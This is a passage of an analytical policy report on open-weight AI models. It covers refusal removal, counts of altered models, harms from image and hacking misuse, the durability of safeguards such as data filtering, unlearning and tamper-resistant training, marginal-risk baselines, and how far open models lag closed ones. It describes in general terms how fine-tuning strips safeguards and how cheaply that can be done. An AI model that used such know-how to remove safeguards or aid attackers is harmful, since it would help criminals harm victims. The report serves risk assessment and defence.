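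On the biology test, accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the refusals hardly changed these scores. Suppose that both models answer 5% of dangerous requests as shipped and 95% after alteration:

| Llama model | As shipped | Refusals removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52 | About 0.5 |
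| 405 billion weights | 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 | 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 | About 0.77 |

The compliance figures here are round numbers at the ends of the study's range, but the real results follow the same pattern. Most of the models scored below 0.05 as shipped, whatever their size. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would have concluded that its largest model was about as safe as its smallest. The one clear exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, which answered many more dangerous requests even before anyone altered it.

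The measure probably understates how much the gap grows, because it gives credit for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that answered every request by guessing at random would still score 0.25. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the small model scores 0.4 and the large one 0.8. The large model's score is then twice the small one's, instead of about one and a half times.

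It may also overstate the danger at every size. The researchers calculated the product as if a model were as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which they acknowledge may be wrong. They also tested only two model families, both from 2024, with fairly basic safeguards. The finding that refusals hide more in larger models is still very plausible, because it requires only that larger models know more and that refusals do not remove that knowledge.

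It is somewhat reassuring that many of the altered models are small. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found, because they run on ordinary computers. The gap is widest in models that fewer people can use. Most of the thousands of altered models are therefore weak evidence about systemic risk, and a handful of altered frontier models would matter more than all of them.

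### What it takes to add harmful ability

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do. To make it more capable, an attacker needs suitable data, skill and hardware.

It is easy to write a few dozen examples of a model agreeing to harmful requests. Examples that teach a model to find unknown flaws in software, or to troubleshoot work with a virus, are much scarcer, and checking them takes an expert. Even OpenAI got little improvement in hacking from further training gpt-oss on a few hundred puzzles. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face, but it searched for material on removing safeguards, so the count is weak evidence of how much specialist data exists. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle getting this data is.

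The only data needed to teach an image model to depict a particular person is photographs of that person, which many people have posted online themselves. This training adds a new ability rather than removing a refusal, and it takes few resources. The resources needed to add a harmful ability depend greatly on the harm.

Hardware matters most for the largest models. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly:

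memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, which take up about 1,500 GB at the usual 16 bits each. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* lists compressed versions of 467 GB, at about 5 bits per weight, and 217 GB, at little more than 2 bits per weight and with a good deal of quality lost. An Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load the 467 GB version. Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion weights and a download of about 1,560 GB.

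These figures rule out most home computers, but an attacker can rent chips. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough for the 467 GB version of GLM-5.3, and cost $16 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. A criminal group could easily afford this, though renting leaves a customer record with the hosting company.

Retraining needs more memory than running the model, so larger models require more skill as well as more hardware. The toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues can alter models of up to about 300 billion weights on one machine with eight H100s. For the 405-billion-weight Llama, the researchers had to write separate code to work on a compressed version. GLM-5.3 is nearly twice that size. Tse and colleagues are right that this concentrates the risk among capable groups. But altering Kimi K2.5 cost under $500, so other groups mainly lack expertise, not money.

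Users of an altered model don't need the hardware to run it if someone else runs it for them. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connect such models to Telegram, so people can use them by sending a chat message. There is commercial demand too. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. Hobbyists then made 73 further copies.

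In the projects that 10a Labs examined, developers of hacking tools usually took an already altered model and added instructions, an interface and connections to ordinary software. They rarely did any training themselves. An attacker who wants more ability will often find it easier to improve the tools around a model than the model itself. Scarce training data limits only attackers who train the model, so an assessor who relies on that scarcity should also ask how much the model gains from better tools.

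### Counting altered models and their users

Researchers have tried to count altered models on public sites. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 of them in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues found 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues counted image models in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025).

| Study | What the researchers counted | Number | Downloads |
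|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original altered language models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | – |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 | – |
| Sokhansanj | Altered language models | 8,608 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Altered language models | 11,598 | 15,461 each, on average |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Image-model variants made to depict real people | Almost 35,000 | Almost 15 million in all |

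The counts of language models overlap and use different definitions, so they can't be added together. They also rely on automated sorting. 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify its candidates in a single pass, without people checking a sample. 10a Labs also looked only at public repositories on Hugging Face, and other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope, could hold many more models.

An "uncensored" label doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with every unsafe request. Sokhansanj found that models with this label complied with 74.1% of them.

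The average of 15,461 downloads is a poor guide to the typical model. It implies about 179 million downloads in all. The tenth most popular model had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 25 million, or 14%, and many of the others probably have very few users. Lin and colleagues also found that only 16.5% of the models carried Hugging Face's label for sensitive content. The label is only a warning, so even perfect labelling would not have blocked any downloads.

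Download counts don't show how many people use an altered model or how many cause harm with it. Some people remove a model's refusals so that they can write fiction and erotica or study security, or because they resent being lectured. 10a Labs looked for more direct evidence of harm in software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It found 1,643 projects that use or recommend an altered model. It classified 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The rest could serve good or bad ends.

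About 30 new projects appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth started before the automated tool made altered models so plentiful. It coincided with the spread of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command and is mentioned by 43% of the projects. Apparently, there were already enough altered models, but the trouble of installing them had held people back.

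Most of these projects look small. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of about seven per project. Only nine are dedicated malware generators. A malicious project on GitHub is evidence that someone wanted to cause harm or show off, but not that the software works or that anyone has used it against a victim.

### Where people have been hurt

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models, where the harm can be traced from the published weights through the altered version to the victim. Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the variants made to depict real people targeted women, from global celebrities to people with small followings on Instagram, and many showed signs of being intended for sexual imagery. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual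 abuse material.

Deleting a variant from a site doesn't undo the release, because anyone who has the original image model can make another. The numbers are a poor guide to biological weapons, though, because making a fake picture takes only the model, while making a weapon also takes materials and difficult laboratory work. None of these studies documents a biological or chemical attack that an altered model made possible.

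The evidence on hacking has strengthened in the past few months. In September 2026, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary by George Balston for the British defence think tank RUSI, urged the government to act "before criminal use becomes routine". Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. In its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out the steps of a break-in. Security testers originally built such programs to check their own defences.

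Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributes much of the attackers' lower cost to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn from failures immediately. Organisations in several sectors have had incidents. One framework was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

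This is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, and an earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that most attackers would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. It is weaker evidence that attackers alter open-weight models. In Martin's account of the warning, the agency did not say whether the models' refusals had been removed or how many attackers used resold access instead. It also described no new kinds of attack. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

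That is reassuring about the type of harm but less so about the amount. Most organisations have some forgotten password or unprotected server that no human attacker has taken the time to find. A cheap model that searches continuously could turn many of these tolerable weaknesses into break-ins, using only methods a skilled person could use.

### How much closed models would have enabled anyway

Attackers use closed models too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their owners used AI for all 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, from scouting a target to damaging it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its summary that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware and that one state-sponsored group turned Anthropic's coding assistant into an autonomous attack platform.

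Cornelißen similarly argues that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier to attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who could afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a closed model. This is probably right for a cautious beginner. But a subscriber can be banned, as those 832 accounts were, and has to keep finding ways around refusals. A group planning months of attacks may be willing to pay for hardware to avoid both problems.

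The evidence is also uneven, because Anthropic runs its own service and can count the accounts it bans, while nobody has comparable logs for open-weight models. Even Anthropic's count is partial, since it chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. Comparing known cases would therefore make closed models look worse than they are, and the bias would be largest for the most dangerous users.

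Released weights can also contribute to attacks on closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes them harder to find. If an attacker then exploits the closed model, the incident will appear in its provider's statistics, even though the published weights helped cause it.

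The useful facts about any single attack are which model the attacker ran, whether someone had altered it, and what the attacker could have used instead. Incident reports seldom include all three. Investigators can ask a closed model's provider for its records, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, they may have to seize the machine. Balston argues that the UK should first clarify how its investigatory powers apply in such cases.

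## Safeguards meant to survive modification

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for all safeguards. Once a model's weights are released, only the safeguards built into them still work against someone who wants to misuse the model, and only until that person removes them. Tse and colleagues therefore say that residual risk depends largely on how durable those safeguards are, and warn that estimates of it are less certain for open-weight models than for models accessed through an API.

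No known safeguard is permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. An attacker has to pay for three things:

cost of undoing a safeguard = suitable data + computing + skilled work

Someone who has a model's weights can easily remove ordinary refusals. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, making a trained model "unlearn" it, and training a model to resist later changes.

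### Filtering the training data

A refusal hides knowledge that is still in the weights. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is one of the most thorough tests of filtering hazardous biology out of pre-training data. The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Around 92% of the pre-training documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the rest by their content. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist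 had caught, including many harmless documents.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions. By the usual formula, training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model that knows none of these facts can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. To correct for such shortcuts, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than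 chance on it. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense.

They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on hazardous biology texts. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge, although it quickly disabled the defences added after training. A bakery chain that fine-tuned a filtered model on its recipes would probably not undo this safeguard by accident.

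The barrier is still low in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the cost of data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The expense and difficulty would stop many amateurs from doing this work themselves.

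### Stronger filters in 2026

Otherwise harmless documents can contain hazardous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute.

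The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model must know a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine, not how hard it is to teach it medicine afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that difficulty and also tested a stronger method, called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, suppression takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them.

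They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights:

| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million tokens |

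Suppression made the attacker's task about 20 times longer, with little harm to the model's general performance. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pre-training.

Document filtering also looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, where it held up against 300 million tokens. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so their numbers are not directly comparable. A developer who reports that a model "resists" some number of tokens should therefore say what counted as failure.

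Filtering also deprives legitimate researchers of the knowledge it removes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this by training separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module left a model much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and give vetted scientists the complete version. The attacks in this study used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability.

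### Unlearning after training

A developer who discovers a problem after training can't filter the data without training the model again. Unlearning takes much less computation because it starts from the finished model. One leading method, circuit breaking, trains small sets of additional weights that scramble the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, while keeping that activity the same for harmless text.

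Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering in ordinary tests but much worse under fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the leading unlearning methods fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps, as refusals do. These methods probably fail because the knowledge is still in the model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge without removing it, so a little further training can uncover it.

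Unlearning has one advantage over filtering, because a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well, while those with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two methods protected better than either alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

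It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper. On the other hand, human experts find answers online more easily than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think models may also search better on subjects they already know. If so, filtering would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

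### Training a model to resist tampering

The third approach prepares the model for an attack. In one version, the developer simulates hostile fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack is less effective. The resulting model still contains the hazardous knowledge but is supposed to be hard to retrain.

An attacker can choose a method the developer didn't simulate. Casper and colleagues note that each of these defences trains the model against only a narrow class of attacks. Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best results are closer to several hundred training steps. Models that resist modification for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use the method.

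Some of this gap comes from how researchers test. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

Filtering has this problem too. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that, at least in short attacks, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse under different test conditions. Missing knowledge may therefore explain less of the original result than it seemed to. Preferring filtering to unlearning is still reasonable, since several groups have found it more durable, but the 10,000-step figure is not a guaranteed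 minimum.

### What filtering suits

Filtering works best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works poorly for general tendencies such as abusiveness, which requires no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to retrain.

Data filtering can also fail when the subject is too narrow. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has succeeded on whole scientific fields but failed in one case on more niche topics. They also report that a filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

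Filtering training data can also remove material for political reasons. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering can be used to suppress specific information, and that a model cannot produce what it never saw unless someone supplies or teaches it. This is a drawback for open-weight models because many products built on them inherit the gap. Publishing the filtering rules would let people see what is missing, though a detailed list of hazardous documents would also help an attacker.

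### Viruses missing from open biology models

Developers of biology models already filter their training data. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and most are open-weight. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the genome model's training data. ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins from the protein model's training data. This made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

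Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on genomes that had been filtered out of its training data improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. The experiment didn't show how much of the filter's effect this reversed, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the fine-tuned model.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with and without viral data. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Removing the viral data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at modelling viral proteins but left them about as good at modelling other proteins.

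Further training on the withheld data then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing and used at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.4% of the model's pre-training compute as estimated by the usual formula. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

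These tests measured predictions about proteins, and a good score falls far short of the ability to make a dangerous virus. They do show that leaving out the data removes an ability from the released model, but that a skilled person can restore it without much difficulty. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would spend almost nothing on data.

More hopefully, the study also found that models trained without certain viral families mostly did not gain the missing ability by learning from other families. Restricting access to the most hazardous sequences might therefore protect open biology models better than filtering alone, although it would do little about sequences that people have already copied.

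### What an assessor can credit before release

The assessor should credit a safeguard with the extra cost it imposes on an attacker, as far as tests support it. On present evidence, that might look like this:

| Safeguard | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|
| Refusals and filters supplied with the model | Fewer accidents and less casual misuse |
| Unlearning | The same, with some protection when users supply hazardous text |
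| Tamper-resistant training | A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, unless outside testers confirm more |
| Training-data filtering | A larger delay, mainly where suitable data is scarce |

None of these safeguards would do much to stop the well-funded attacker OpenAI considered when it assessed gpt-oss. They would be more of an obstacle to a small group with little expertise, but only until someone else posted a copy with the safeguards removed.

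The developer should compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one before attributing a low score to filtering, because the model might just be weak in general. The unfiltered model can be smaller, but the assessor then has to allow for the difference in scale. Testers should also try giving the filtered model relevant text, fine-tuning it, and doing both together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key gap in the evidence, so a cautious assessor would assume they are less effective than the tests suggest.

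The developer has to choose the data filter before pre-training, but may not learn that it failed until a long training run is over. The developer must then train again, rely on a weaker safeguard or keep the weights private. An assessor who wants filtering to count as a safeguard should therefore ask about it while the developer is still planning the model.

### Why hacking is the hardest case

Filtering suits biology relatively well, because a model can be useful to most people without knowing much about dangerous viruses. It suits software less well, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Even if a developer removed every article about hacking, the model would still learn how programs work from ordinary code. Removing that code as well would make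 the model much less useful for programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

Roland and colleagues isolated a cybersecurity module, but it had learned from research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such papers. Their results provide little evidence about whether a model without the module could break into a computer.

Much of the ability can also come from post-training, as it did with GLM-5.3, and filtering the pre-training data would not have prevented that training. Scarce data is less of an obstacle here than in biology, because a computer, rather than an expert, can often check whether an attempt worked.

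Making a model ignorant of malicious code would also hurt defenders. Such a model might have been useless to Hugging Face when it investigated its break-in. Until someone demonstrates a durable safeguard for this kind of skill, an assessor should assume that attackers can use all the hacking ability that retraining and better tools can draw out of the published weights.

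## Comparing a new model with what is already available

Even if attackers can use everything in a model's weights, publishing those weights may add little danger. A similar model may already be free to download, or a search engine may give the same answers. Researchers call the danger that a release adds its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that assessors should judge open models by how much risk they add compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another reference point that suits the question. In July 2024, NTIA used the same idea in its report advising the US government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict the ones then available. Many commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported the approach.

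Comparing a new model with what is already available helps show whether restricting it would hinder attackers. Suppose a law bans a model because it can explain how a dangerous virus spreads. If an encyclopaedia explains this just as well, the ban deprives the public of the model without making an attack harder.

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risks from similar closed models, from smaller models and non-AI technology, and from weights that are already public. It must exceed all of them, so one equally dangerous alternative brings the marginal risk to zero. This test is generous to developers, but NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

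### Six steps and two cases

Kapoor and colleagues break the comparison into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
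6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, against its framework for assessing the risk added by open models. It found six of them incomplete. Those six aren't necessarily wrong, but none shows by itself that open models increased the risk. One, for example, found that language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet.

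Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, find flaws faster | People make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Free tools have long automated part of the work | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already allow it |
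| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Fine-tuned models depict specific people, and there are known victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can search their own systems with the same tools | Poor, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People go on misusing the models already released |
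| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The finding on images has held up well. The finding on software flaws was reasonable at the time but is now out of date. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This was a research experiment, but the UK's cyber agency has since reported real attackers using open models.

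Even an up-to-date comparison isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding the model, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is whatever the assessor compares the new model with. Suppose novices attempt 100 harmless tasks that stand in for steps in a cyberattack. With a new open-weight model, stripped of its refusals, they complete 55. These numbers are invented:

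| What the novices could use instead | Tasks completed | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Books and search engines, no AI | 10 | 45 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 50 | 5 |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards working | 20 | 35 |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 70 | −15 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these differences. The most relevant baseline for deciding whether to publish a particular model is the best alternative that attackers would actually have if the developer withheld it, whereas the world without AI is the most relevant baseline for judging how much danger AI has added overall.

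The closed-model baseline is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how well the safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work, but it is also a mistake to assume that they fail. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, yet the model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. An attacker who faces refusals and account bans elsewhere gains more from such a model than one would expect from its capability scores. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 on capability, so its comparison left out this gain.

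Price matters too. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), each attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. With $1,000, an attacker could afford 11 attempts with Claude or about 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model was weaker in this test, but the extra attempts might partly make up for that.

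### When one model replaces another

The marginal-risk argument depends on attackers using the new model instead of an existing one, not in addition to it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption for companies that want to relax their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold, and they think the third is unlikely because models have different strengths.

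The same doubts apply to publishing weights. A famous company's model may reach people who had never heard of an equally capable one from a small laboratory, and it may also be easier to run.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives bad medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms additional people. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* argues against the whole idea of marginal risk using the analogy of a virology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The analogy is good, but it counts more against misuse of the concept than against the concept itself. A second, independent laboratory with the same poor security would raise the monthly chance from 1% to 1.99%. Its marginal risk is therefore nearly the full 1%, so a correct calculation would not excuse it.

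### Eight small increases

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk already present:

risk after *n* releases = starting risk × 1.1^*n*

After four releases, the risk is 1.46 times the initial risk. After eight, it is about 2.1 times, even though all eight models passed. If that initial risk was a 1% chance of some disaster each year, it is now above 2%, a level nobody decided was acceptable.

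The real increase could be smaller, because not every release would use its full allowance and defences can improve in the meantime. If better security cut the risk by about 9% after each release, the total would stay flat. The increase could also be larger, because nobody can measure a 10% change in the risk of a rare disaster, and NTIA calls quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult". Developers could unknowingly approve a model that adds 20%, and eight such releases would multiply the risk by 4.3.

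*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Absolute figures also show some of the compounding. In the example, the first release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk and the eighth adds 0.19, so a limit of 0.1 points per release would have stopped every release after the first, unless defences had improved. But increases that each stay within the limit can still add up.

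When developers judge a new model against their competitors' models, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks indicated that they might take rivals' models into account. DeepSeek's release tiers also use baselines of this kind. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

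Open weights also make the baseline hard to lower again, because every later developer can point to copies that nobody can recall.

### A fixed baseline and regular reviews

One remedy is to measure every model against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists inconsistent baselines as an unsolved problem.

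With a fixed baseline, the eighth model in the example counts as a 114% increase instead of a 10% one. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted in June 2025 that fixed standards could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for deciding whether to release a single model once several published models exceed the limit. Every comparable new model then fails, even though withholding it may not protect anyone.

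Reporting two increases in risk is better than reporting one. The increase over the best available alternative indicates what withholding the model would achieve, and the increase since a fixed year indicates how much risk has built up. If the first is small and the second is large, withholding the model won't help much, but society needs better defences and the next developer should be allowed to add less risk.

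The other remedy is to review the total regularly. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the threshold for an acceptable release. A single company is badly placed to do this because it knows little about its rivals' models and has a commercial interest in the result. A government institute that tests many models could do it better. No one can reverse the releases that produced the total, so the review has to happen before the total reaches the limit.

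Williams and colleagues read the European Code of Practice as allowing developers to consider existing open models when deciding how well to protect their own weights from theft. They find it less clear whether developers may do the same for other safety measures.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Any comparison with closed models requires an estimate of how far behind open models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, which is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored as well.

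The most detailed measurement for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

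Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber capability in October and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the matching closed models as "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. If so, the lag when GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August would have been about five months, and the gap did not necessarily widen after July.

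General benchmarks give shorter lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January on Epoch AI's general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November and has grown by one day each day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

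| Measurement | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
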